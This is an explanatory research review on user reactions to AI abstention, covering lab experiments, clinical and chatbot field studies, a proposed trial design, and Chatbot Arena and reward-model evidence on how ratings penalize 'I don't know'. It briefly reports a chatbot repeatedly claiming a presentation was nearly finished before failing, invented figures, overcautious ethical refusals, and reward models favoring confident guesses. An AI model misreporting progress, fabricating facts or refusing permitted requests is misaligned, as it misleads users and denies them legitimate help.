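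One group of participants saw nine true and nine false answers. Two groups saw eight of each and two non-answers, and two more saw seven of each and four non-answers. The non-answer was "I'm unable to answer that question." One group at each frequency also saw a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5.

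| Non-answers out of 18 | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: non-answers | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

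People rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the true ones, but were still much more satisfied with them than with non-answers. The false answers averaged about 3.1 for accuracy, the middle of the scale, so many participants probably believed some of them and may have been satisfied with them for that reason. The averages don't separate out satisfaction with answers that participants recognized as false, so we can't tell whether people knowingly preferred a false answer to a non-answer.

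Other features of the experiment made non-answers look bad. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. The rating form asked how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", wording likely to lower scores when the AI gave no answer. When the researchers asked at the end whether people would rather get some answer from an AI than none, the average response was 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral.

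Giving a reason raised satisfaction with non-answers from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two of them. When there were four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for abstaining too often. Repetition may also have played a part, because people given four explained non-answers read each of the two stock reasons twice, in nearly the same words, and could have found them formulaic. The experiment didn't test reasons specific to each question. Without a reason, frequency made no difference to satisfaction, but scores so close to the minimum of 1 had little room to fall.

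### The system as a whole

After the last question, participants rated the system on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it again. The system that never abstained averaged about 3.35 out of 5, and the four systems that abstained averaged between 3.21 and 3.32. These differences weren't statistically significant, and the study was large enough that a true drop of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

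Average satisfaction per reply works out at 3.38 for people who saw no non-answers and 2.91 for those who saw four without reasons. Surprisingly, this difference of nearly half a point had at most a small effect on the final judgment. This fits an earlier finding by Papenmeier and colleagues that people rated an abstaining system as no less competent or trustworthy than one that always made a suggestion.

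Abstaining didn't improve people's opinion of the remaining answers either. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate than answers from the system that never abstained. They also didn't think the AI was more confident in them, though saying "I'm unable to answer" to some questions could have suggested that it was fairly sure of the answers it did give.

Participants were right not to assume that the abstaining system was more reliable. Half of the answers in every group were false, because the non-answers had replaced equal numbers of true and false answers. Participants couldn't have learned this from experience, since nobody told them which answers were right. The result is good evidence that people don't automatically assume an abstaining system is more reliable, but it doesn't show what they would conclude if the system were more reliable and they could check.

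The researchers also couldn't test whether a non-answer changed how people rated the next few answers, because the questions came in random order. The similar ratings across the five groups suggest that any effect was small or short-lived. The instructions told participants that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI text, so they were probably looking for mistakes, which may have made the false answers less convincing than they would be in ordinary use.

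### People who want a definite answer

The similar overall ratings hide a difference between people. *Need for cognitive closure* is a psychologists' term for the desire for definite answers and the dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it before the questions began, with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The table shows the overall rating of the system that their analysis predicts for people at three levels. (Low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

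| Need for closure | System never abstained | System abstained (average of four groups) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 3.30 | +0.24 |
| Average | 3.35 | 3.26 | −0.09 |
| High | 3.64 | 3.23 | −0.41 |

The drop was significant only among people with a high need for closure. Whether the system abstained two or four times made no detectable difference to them, so two non-answers may be enough to cause the drop.

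People with a high need for closure showed stronger dislike only when they judged the system as a whole. Their ratings of individual replies don't suggest that each non-answer annoyed them more. The gap in satisfaction between answers and non-answers was about 1.9 points for them and 2.0 for people with a low need for closure.

People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. Offering these users a version that abstains less would expose them to more errors, which would mislead them more easily than other users. Nahar and colleagues suggest keeping the threshold for answering where it is and giving these users fuller explanations and clearer next steps.

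### An adviser that sometimes says nothing

Ratings don't show whether people will act on the next answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. Its 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. In one, a 30-year-old has $20,000 in a retirement account and won't touch it for 30 years. The options include a single technology company's stock, a gold fund, a mix of stock and bond funds, and a fund that adjusts its investments as the investor ages. Each decision had two good options (here, the last two) and two or three clearly worse ones.

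Every decision followed the same steps:

1. The participant chose an option and rated their confidence in it.
2. The AI either gave advice, with an explanation, or displayed "No advice available."
3. The participant kept the first choice or changed it.

Nobody learned whether a choice was right. The two groups had the same experience except in the middle four decisions:

| Decisions | Abstaining AI | Always-advising AI |
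|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Confirms a good choice or corrects a bad one | Same |
| 3–6 | Silent on two, chosen at random; otherwise as before | On two, chosen at random, recommends a good option other than the participant's; otherwise as before |
| 7–8 | Always recommends a good option other than the participant's | Same |

The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option in decisions 7 and 8. Before starting, participants had rated how well statements such as "I know how to make complex financial decisions" described them. The paper calls the 115 people with the highest self-ratings "experts", although nobody checked their qualifications.

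| | Always-advising AI | Abstaining AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The experiment establishes fairly well that experts and non-experts reacted differently (p = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as their initial confidence). The change within each group is less certain. The standard errors in the paper imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the rise among experts before any adjustment, and the fall among non-experts could easily be chance. The difference between the groups also depends on a strict definition of expertise. It shrank and lost significance when the researchers counted people with middling scores as experts, and it grew when they kept only the most confident.

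Across all participants, the acceptance rate averaged 64% with either AI, so a company that compared the two systems on a mixed group of users would have found no effect. The researchers had recruited extra people from both ends of the expertise scale, so a different mix of users could give a different average. Wolczynski and colleagues also found that people's self-rated expertise predicted how they reacted to the abstaining AI, but how often their first choices were good did not.

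### The effort of weighing advice

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to *cognitive burden*, the mental effort of reconciling the AI's recommendations with one's own judgment. Confident people who have already made a choice have to decide whether to defer every time the AI recommends something. This becomes tiring, so they are relieved of some effort when the AI gives no recommendation. Less confident people don't get this relief because they find the decision itself hard, and they have lost some help with it. The researchers cite a 2022 field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's findings because engaging with them took so much effort.

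After the eight decisions, participants rated three statements about burden on a five-point scale, such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI." Self-rated experts averaged 2.64 with the AI that always gave advice and 2.14 with the one that abstained. The other participants averaged 2.81 with each. The burden account predicts this pattern.

But burden seems to explain only a small part of the change in behavior. The researchers estimated that lower burden accounted for 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point rise in experts' acceptance. They also report that abstention had almost no effect on acceptance once they had accounted for burden, but this doesn't show that burden explains the whole rise. Their calculation assumed that the remaining effect was the same for experts and everyone else. Since the average effect across all participants was already close to zero, the remainder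 would have been small even if burden had played no part.

People also reported their burden after they had accepted or rejected the advice, so those who had mostly accepted it may have remembered the AI as less demanding. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with the burden explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Before and after the first silence

To find out whether abstention made experts more receptive or constant advice made them less so, the researchers compared experts' behavior before and after the two groups' experiences diverged. That point was the AI's first silence for one group and its first alternative recommendation for the other. The researchers used only decisions where the expert's first choice was bad, so the AI was always correcting a real mistake. The table shows how often experts accepted the correction.

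| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining AI | 60.6% | 67.2% |
| Always-advising AI | 56.7% | 41.4% |

Most of the gap comes from the fall in the second row, so Wolczynski and colleagues describe abstention as preserving experts' willingness to take advice. The gap afterwards was statistically significant, but the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and the analysis covers only 182 decisions.

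If constant advice wears down experts within eight decisions, it could do much more damage over months of work. Whether it would depends on what caused the fall, and the always-advising AI did something that an ordinary adviser wouldn't.

### Silence compared with second-guessing

In two of the middle four decisions, the always-advising AI recommended a different option even if the participant had already chosen a good one. Suppose an expert picks the fund that adjusts with age, a sound choice, and the AI tells them to switch to the mix of stocks and bonds. The advice is pointless, though not wrong, and an expert could reasonably conclude that the AI's advice isn't worth much. People with this AI had an average of 3.05 disagreements with it in the first six decisions, compared with 1.02 for people with the abstaining AI. The higher acceptance under abstention might therefore be due entirely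 to fewer pointless recommendations.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this. Among the 55 experts with the always-advising AI, those who had encountered more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. If anything, acceptance fell more among those who had encountered less disagreement (18.5 percentage points, compared with 10.9). Experts' acceptance changed with the stage of the experiment rather than the number of disagreements so far.

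These checks are weaker than they look. Every expert with the always-advising AI got exactly two of the alternative recommendations, so their totals differed only because the AI also corrected their mistakes. Experts with high totals had chosen badly more often and may have had more reason to listen. The analysis can't show what would have happened without the two alternative recommendations, because everyone in that group got them. A third group, with an AI that always advised but confirmed every good choice, would settle the question.

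Participants also read different descriptions of the two AIs. Those with the abstaining AI read that it gave advice only when it would be "highly valuable" and that its advice was "high-confidence, high-value input". It actually stayed silent at random. The other AI's description was also favorable, but praised its broad coverage. Perhaps experts accepted more advice from the abstaining AI because they had read that its advice was special.

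The researchers give three reasons to doubt this. First, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence, although they had already read the descriptions. This is weak evidence on its own, because so few decisions came before the first silence. The gap was 3.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with a true difference of roughly 25 points in either direction. Second, the same flattering text didn't raise acceptance among everyone else. The third reason is more convincing than the first. If experts had thought the abstaining AI's advice was rarer and better, they should have reported more confidence in it, but they didn't. In the last two decisions, they rated their confidence in the advice at 76 out of 100 with the abstaining AI and 78 with the other.

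A well-run service would probably also describe its abstentions favorably, so the description is less of a problem for predicting how its users would react. But the results may not carry over to a chatbot that says "I don't know" without explaining its policy. They may not carry over even with an explanation, because telling users that no advice is available is different from admitting ignorance.

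### Acceptance and better decisions

Accepting more advice doesn't always improve decisions. In decisions 7 and 8, 62% of first choices were already good, so most of the switches the AI recommended were from one good option to another. Experts' acceptance rose more when their first choice was bad, but even then the rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Experts did make more good final choices in those two decisions with the abstaining AI (87%) than with the other (78%). Part of this gap existed before the AI gave any advice, when the figures were 71% and 65%. After adjusting for people's first choices, the researchers still found that abstention helped experts significantly more than it helped everyone else, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

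The results for the last two decisions leave out the harm from the AI's abstentions in decisions 3 to 6. The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so whenever it abstained after someone had chosen badly, the mistake went uncorrected. Over decisions 3 to 8, experts finished with a good choice about 84% of the time with the abstaining AI and 83% with the other, so for them the harm and benefits roughly canceled out. Everyone else finished with a good choice about 84% of the time with the abstaining AI and 92% with the other.

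A model that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would do better than the adviser in this experiment, because many of its abstentions would prevent errors. Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately removed that benefit to study how people react to silence itself, so their experiment is a poor guide to whether an abstaining adviser is worth having.

### Rarer advice over fifty decisions

An earlier experiment supports the idea that people respond more to advice when they get less of it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person judged 50 defendants and made their own estimate first. One group always saw an algorithm's estimate, another saw it only for defendants chosen at random, and a third saw it only when a trained selector predicted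 it would be better than the person's own.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Adopted it exactly when it differed from their own | Score for final estimates (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 31% | 0.770 |
| At random | 68% | 0.755 |
| When likely to help | 74% | 0.781 |

The difference in acceptance is very large. Even in the group that got advice at random, people who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it, but their experiment can't separate this from other differences between the groups.

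The last column shows that higher acceptance does not always mean better estimates. People who saw the algorithm's estimate on randomly chosen cases adopted it more than twice as often as those who always saw it, but their final estimates were slightly worse because they had no help on many cases where it would have been useful. Only the group with well-placed advice did better than the group that always got it.

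Noti and Chen's participants were online workers, and probably few of them thought of themselves as experts on bail. If rarer advice made them more receptive, self-rated expertise can't fully explain Wolczynski and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the non-experts in the financial study already accepted 73% of the advice when the AI always gave it, which left less room for a rise. Eight decisions may also be too few for ordinary users to tire of advice.

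### Three reactions to the same silence

The two 2026 experiments seem to disagree about whether people mind abstention because they measured different reactions, all of which one person could have. A confident investor whose AI has just declined to advise her might rate that reply 1 out of 5 because it was no use to her. Asked about the AI itself an hour later, she might rate it as highly as ever. When it next makes a recommendation, she might consider it more carefully because she has had fewer recommendations to deal with.

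Non-answers didn't make Nahar and colleagues' participants believe the remaining answers more, and they didn't make Wolczynski and colleagues' experts more confident in the AI's recommendations either. The experts relied on the AI more, even though their stated trust in its advice stayed the same. Researchers would have missed this change if they had used only a questionnaire, and might have mistaken it for growing trust if they had looked only at behavior.

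Both experiments also found an average effect near zero, but users differed in how they reacted. Those who reacted badly to abstention were people who wanted definite answers in one experiment, and possibly people who doubted their own knowledge in the other. No one has measured both traits in the same study, so it isn't clear whether these are largely the same people. Familiarity with AI may also matter. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians in their study who had used AI tools before coped better with withheld predictions because they understood the tools' weaknesses.

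Both experiments tested modest amounts of abstention. Nahar and colleagues' most cautious system declined 22% of questions, and Wolczynski and colleagues' AI gave no advice on two of eight decisions. These rates are close to that of the model in the earlier example when it answers 80 of every 100 questions. At an error penalty of λ = 3, the same model should answer only 50, and neither experiment tested that much abstention. Noti and Chen's trained selector withheld advice on 63% of cases, but its users had already made their own estimates, so they still had an answer when it gave no advice.

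Unlike these participants, chatbot users can leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of real conversations to estimate how refusals affect whether they do, comparing what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The others showed no clear effect. These figures are for refusals in general, not for abstentions alone. Re-engagement isn't always a good sign. One model's refusals appeared to increase it, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who kept retrying the request.

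Perhaps the biggest gap in both 2026 experiments is that participants never learned which answers were right. Nahar and colleagues' study never showed people that an answer was false, whereas people in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game saw the system's confident errors and bet less on it afterwards. Feedback can also make an AI more persuasive. When Jones and colleagues told people the right answer after each conversation, a model that always argued for the right answer persuaded 80% of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For a model that was right half the time, the share fell from 77% to 54%. Wolczynski and colleagues' AI never gave bad advice, so with feedback, the experts who received its advice on every decision might have come to accept more of it. Abstention would then have had no decline in acceptance to prevent.

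## Measuring trust in real use over weeks and months

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and participants couldn't switch to another chatbot or stop using AI. To learn how abstention affects trust in ordinary use, researchers would have to make a real chatbot abstain more often with some users than with others and follow both groups for weeks. No such randomized field trial seems to have been published. Existing field research covers related matters, such as how people react to a chatbot's errors or to alerts that keep interrupting them.

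### Chatbot users who put up with errors

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people who used a chatbot every day (18 in New York, 14 in Berlin and 19 in Singapore). Between April and July 2025, participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again. Participants most often reported that AI had made them more capable of shaping their own lives. Those who felt this way rarely changed their habits after an error, even a serious one.

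A business owner whom Beacock and colleagues call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her escape a religious cult. A medical student called Sal got investment advice containing an invented figure and laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. They conclude that such users weigh what they gain against what an error might cost, and that theories based on trust don't explain their behavior well.

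The study recruited only daily users, so it missed people who had already quit because of errors. It also relied on participants to report whether their habits had changed. Google funded it, and several of the researchers work there. Most importantly, it concerned errors and failures, not abstentions. Rhonda's chatbot did the opposite of abstaining, and an early "I can't make this" would have given her more time to do it herself.

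People can keep using a chatbot and still trust it less. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Hallucinations had greatly reduced trust for 31% and slightly reduced it for 20%, while 49% reported no change. Some of those who lost trust hadn't known about hallucinations and seem to have lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. The survey didn't measure the same person's trust before and after an error.

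### Professionals with advice on every case

Hospitals have longer records because doctors there have worked with AI for years. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of observation in one American hospital, where 40 radiologists in three departments worked through more than 1,000 cases. The radiologists judged each scan before looking at an AI tool's result, which usually differed from their own and came without an explanation.

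Radiologists in the lung department re-examined the disputed areas, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans. They often changed their minds, and one called the tool "mission-critical." Breast radiologists, who saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, mostly dismissed the results after a quick look. Radiologists who estimated children's bone age from X-rays also rarely changed their assessments. Their tool gave ages such as "6 years 4 months", while they worked in whole years and had only one image to re-examine.

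Lebovitz and colleagues point out that doctors normally ask a colleague for an opinion only when they are in doubt, whereas these tools gave an opinion on every case. An AI that gave advice less often might have held the breast radiologists' attention. But the lung radiologists also got advice on every case and kept using it, so constant advice can't be the whole explanation. An abstaining tool would also withhold advice when its own confidence was low, which may be when the doctor most wants help. In the Serengeti experiment, photos that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too.

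Acceptance of AI advice can also rise with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, analysed 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists had checked for blood clots in the lungs with an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have become less critical of it, which would be a warning sign. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell which, and the tool's interface also improved during those years.

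### Repeated alerts

Every non-answer takes some of the user's attention without giving them what they asked for. The closest comparison with a long record is the pop-up alert in medical software, which doctors often dismiss. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to about 1.6 million alerts between 2010 and 2013. Most of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

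The researchers tested whether this was because clinicians were overloaded or because they were growing numb to particular alerts. Overload would mean that clinicians who got more alerts, or more uninformative ones, accepted fewer. Growing numb to an alert would mean that acceptance started high and then declined. The evidence favored overload. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so three more reminders would correspond to a rate about two thirds lower. It was also 10% lower for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu shots, which many patients had probably had elsewhere by late in the season.

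Ancker and colleagues didn't assign alerts at random, so clinicians who got more of them may have differed in other ways. Also, unlike a non-answer, which follows a user's question, an alert interrupts someone who didn't ask for it. But if chatbot users react similarly, ten identical non-answers in one afternoon could do more harm than the same ten over a month. A field trial should therefore record both how many non-answers each user gets and how close together they come.

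### A deployed system that abstains

A system in Thailand that screens photos of the retina for diabetic eye disease comes closer to abstention, because it can return "ungradable" when a photo is blurred or too dark. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Lighting varied between clinics and affected the photos. Staff could be frustrated when they disagreed with the system about whether a photo was good enough.

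At first, every patient with an ungradable photo automatically got a referral to an eye specialist. For some, that meant unnecessary travel, missed work and worry. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed these photos alongside the patient's records. This made each abstention less burdensome without changing when the system abstained. The study's visits took place over eight months, but it had no comparison group with a different threshold, so it can't show how much abstention the nurses would have accepted.

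Customer-service chatbots that hand difficult questions to a person would also suit a study of abstention, but none of the field studies described here followed users of these chatbots.

### The prediction that users would leave

These studies did not test Wei Xing's prediction, in *The Conversation* in September 2025, that frequent non-answers would drive users away. The air-quality displays he cited as evidence still showed a reading when it was uncertain, and they served only one purpose. A chatbot that declines a history question may still fix the user's code later, and Rhonda's loyalty suggests that such benefits can outweigh a failure. But the failure in her case was an error, and she might have been less patient with a chatbot that declined a third of her questions.

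Kireyev's analysis of real conversations is better evidence, but it measures the effect of single refusals. Xing's claim is about the effect of many non-answers, and a company with a popular chatbot could test it directly.

### A trial with real users

Such a trial could work as follows:

1. *Assign users at random.* Each user gets one version and keeps it. If the company randomized by question instead, everyone would get a mixture, and nobody would build up experience with a single version.
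2. *Change only the threshold.* All groups use the same model and the same wording for non-answers, with the threshold applied outside the model. Graders can then check a sample of the withheld answers to find out which abstentions were justified.
3. *Measure trust and habits at the start,* before anyone's version changes.
4. *Run for at least 12 weeks.* By the earlier calculation, a user would need about 80 days to notice the higher accuracy of the most cautious version below, and about 200 for the moderate one.

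If users' questions resembled the batch of 100, three groups would have these experiences:

| Version | Threshold | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Non-answers per 100 questions | Non-answers in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | None | 25.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 50% | 11.5 | 20 | 84 |
| Cautious | 75% | 2.5 | 50 | 210 |

The last column assumes five questions a day. Nahar and colleagues' participants got at most four non-answers, so even the moderate version would involve far more non-answers than the laboratory evidence covers.

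A fourth group could get non-answers to 20 of every 100 questions, chosen at random. About a quarter of its remaining answers would still be wrong, so comparing it with the moderate group would separate people's dislike of non-answers from the benefit of fewer errors. But the company would be withholding good answers on purpose, which is hard to defend except for trivial questions.

No single measure is enough:

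| Measure | How to record it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Share of users active in the final week | People who return but take some questions elsewhere |
| Checking | Clicks on sources, requests to verify, short surveys | Phone calls, books and other websites |
| Adoption of right and wrong answers | Ask a random sample of users what they did with an answer, then grade it | Answers that people forget or misreport |
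| Trust | The same questionnaire at the start and in weeks 1, 4, 8 and 12 | People who have left or don't reply |

A participant in Beacock and colleagues' study illustrates the gap in the first row. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, he took the task to DeepSeek. ChatGPT remained his usual chatbot, so a record of return visits would have shown nothing unusual.

The trial should record how often users check answers, because checking is closely related to trust and can be observed. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often when checking takes time or effort. In one strategy from its mathematical model, a user checks every time until the system has behaved well for several rounds in a row, then checks only occasionally. With three good rounds and a one-in-ten chance of checking after that, the user would check about 13 times in 100 rounds. Whether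 that is wise depends on how reliable the system remains, so the trial also has to grade the answers that users didn't check.

### How many users the trial needs

Suppose that 40% of people who get the version that always answers are still using it at the end, and the company wants to know if abstention lowers this to 39%. A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

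Here $p_1$ is 0.40 and $p_2$ is 0.39. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.240+0.238)}{0.0001} \approx 37{,}500,$$

or about 38,000 users per group after rounding up. Comparing two abstaining versions with the original gives chance two opportunities to produce a false alarm. A simple correction for this raises the number to about 45,000 per group, or some 136,000 in all.

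The number is so large because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take only about 1,500 users per group. A university team with 500 people in each group could reliably detect only a fall of about 8.5 points or more. If it found no significant change, users might still be leaving in numbers that matter to a company.

A trial would have to be larger still to compare different kinds of users, who reacted differently in the laboratory. Detecting a one-point difference in effect between two equal halves of the users, such as those with high and low need for closure, would take about four times as many people, or 150,000 per group.

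Questionnaires need far fewer participants. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, about 1,600 replies per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

### Misleading results

Users who leave also tend to drop out of later surveys, which can make trust appear to rise when it hasn't. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 users each have an average trust rating of 3 out of 5, with half the users at 4 and half at 2, and nobody's rating ever changes. In the group that always gets answers, 40% of both halves stay, so the average remains 3. In the group whose model sometimes abstains, 40% of the users at 4 stay but only 20% of those at 2, so the average among the 300 who remain is 3.33. A survey of current users would make abstention appear to raise trust by a third of a point, when it only caused more low-trust users to leave.

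The company can reduce this problem by paying a random sample of users to answer the final survey, whether or not they have left. It should also report results for everyone it assigned to each version, because comparing only the people who stayed would undo the randomization.

Early reactions may also fade. Existing users will notice a sudden run of non-answers because they remember the old version, so the trial should report new users separately. Other reactions may not appear until after the trial ends. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. At a steady pace, that decline would be less than two percentage points in the first month. Keeping a smaller set of users on their assigned versions for a year would help catch slow changes.

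People may complain less about a chatbot's non-answers without having adjusted to them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because staff didn't rely on them. Chatbot users might likewise stop minding non-answers because they no longer ask important questions. The trial should therefore track what people ask about as well as how often they return.

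Retention can also be high because people trust a system too much. Suppose the version that always answers keeps 40% of its users, the moderate version keeps 39%, and people act on 80% of the answers they get from either. Per 100 questions, users of the first version would act on about 20 wrong answers, and users of the second on about 9. A company that looked only at retention would choose the version that misleads people more than twice as often. In Bashir and colleagues' model, which covers safe and unsafe products in general, one stable long-run outcome is an unsafe system that nearly everyone uses. To avoid that outcome, penalties for unsafe products must exceed the extra cost of safety, and checking must be easy enough that users still do it now and then.

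## Whether user ratings train abstention away

Users' ratings of individual replies arrive immediately, so a company can learn what users like without waiting 12 weeks, and it can use those ratings in training. If users rate "I don't know" below a confident guess, each new round of training on the ratings could undo some of the abstention the model learned earlier.

User ratings can train abstention away only if people rate non-answers below guesses, reward models learn that preference, and models trained on the resulting scores abstain less. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it, and almost no studies have measured the last step directly.

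### What people choose when one reply is a non-answer

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. In an *ethical refusal*, the model declined on safety, legal or moral grounds. In a *technical refusal*, it declined because it lacked the information or ability to answer. In a *disclaimer*, it mentioned one of these problems but attempted the task anyway.

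| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for the models involved and for features such as reply length.

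Users penalize safety refusals more than abstention, and many of those refusals may have been overcautious. An OpenAI content filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, including requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games.

Technical refusals are closer to abstention, although they also include cases where the model lacked a tool or couldn't browse the web. Pasch's example is a question about the current price of gold, which a model without live data can't answer. A rival model that names a price will look more helpful whether or not the price is right. Pasch didn't record whether the winning answers were correct. If most of them were, visitors had good reason to choose them, and the 13% is little evidence of how a non-answer fares against a wrong guess.

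The experiment by Nahar and colleagues fills that gap. The researchers knew which answers were false, and participants still rated those answers well above non-answers. The participants hadn't chosen the questions, whereas Arena visitors ask their own. Since the two studies have different weaknesses but similar results, it is fairly safe to conclude that people tend to rate a non-answer below a guess when they can't easily tell that the guess is wrong.

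Better wording recovers only a little of the loss. Among technical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in engagement with the prompt raised the win rate by just 2.5 points, and longer refusals did no better than short ones. Attempting an answer helped much more, since the penalty for a technical disclaimer was about 10 points, less than half the penalty for a technical refusal. Training on choices like these would therefore encourage a model to replace "I don't know" with "I'm not sure, but…" even when its guess is wrong.

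Refusals may also affect which company's model people use. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) built a statistical model of users' choices on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares but refused more prompts, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that requiring the same moderation policy for all models could strengthen the proprietary ones.

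Their results concern refusals under content policies, so they don't apply directly to abstentions where the model doesn't know the answer. A user whose risky request is refused may find another model that fulfills it, but when no model knows a fact, the only answer a user can get by switching is a made-up one. Still, if users can't tell made-up answers from correct ones, a developer whose model abstains more than its competitors has reason to worry about losing them.

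### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Reward models usually learn from choices between replies with the help of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each reply gets a score $r$, and the chance that people choose reply A over reply B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that these predictions fit the choices people made.

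Excluding ties, technical refusals won 26% of their comparisons in Pasch's data and ethical refusals won 14%. The formula converts those shares to scores about 1.1 and 1.9 points below a typical rival's. It doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so if people choose a false answer because it looks right, the reward model learns to give it a high score.

Reward models seem to penalize doubt, sometimes more than the raters did. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's…" scored 0.82, and replies with doubtful phrases scored −1.86. If the scores are taken literally, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful replies means that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

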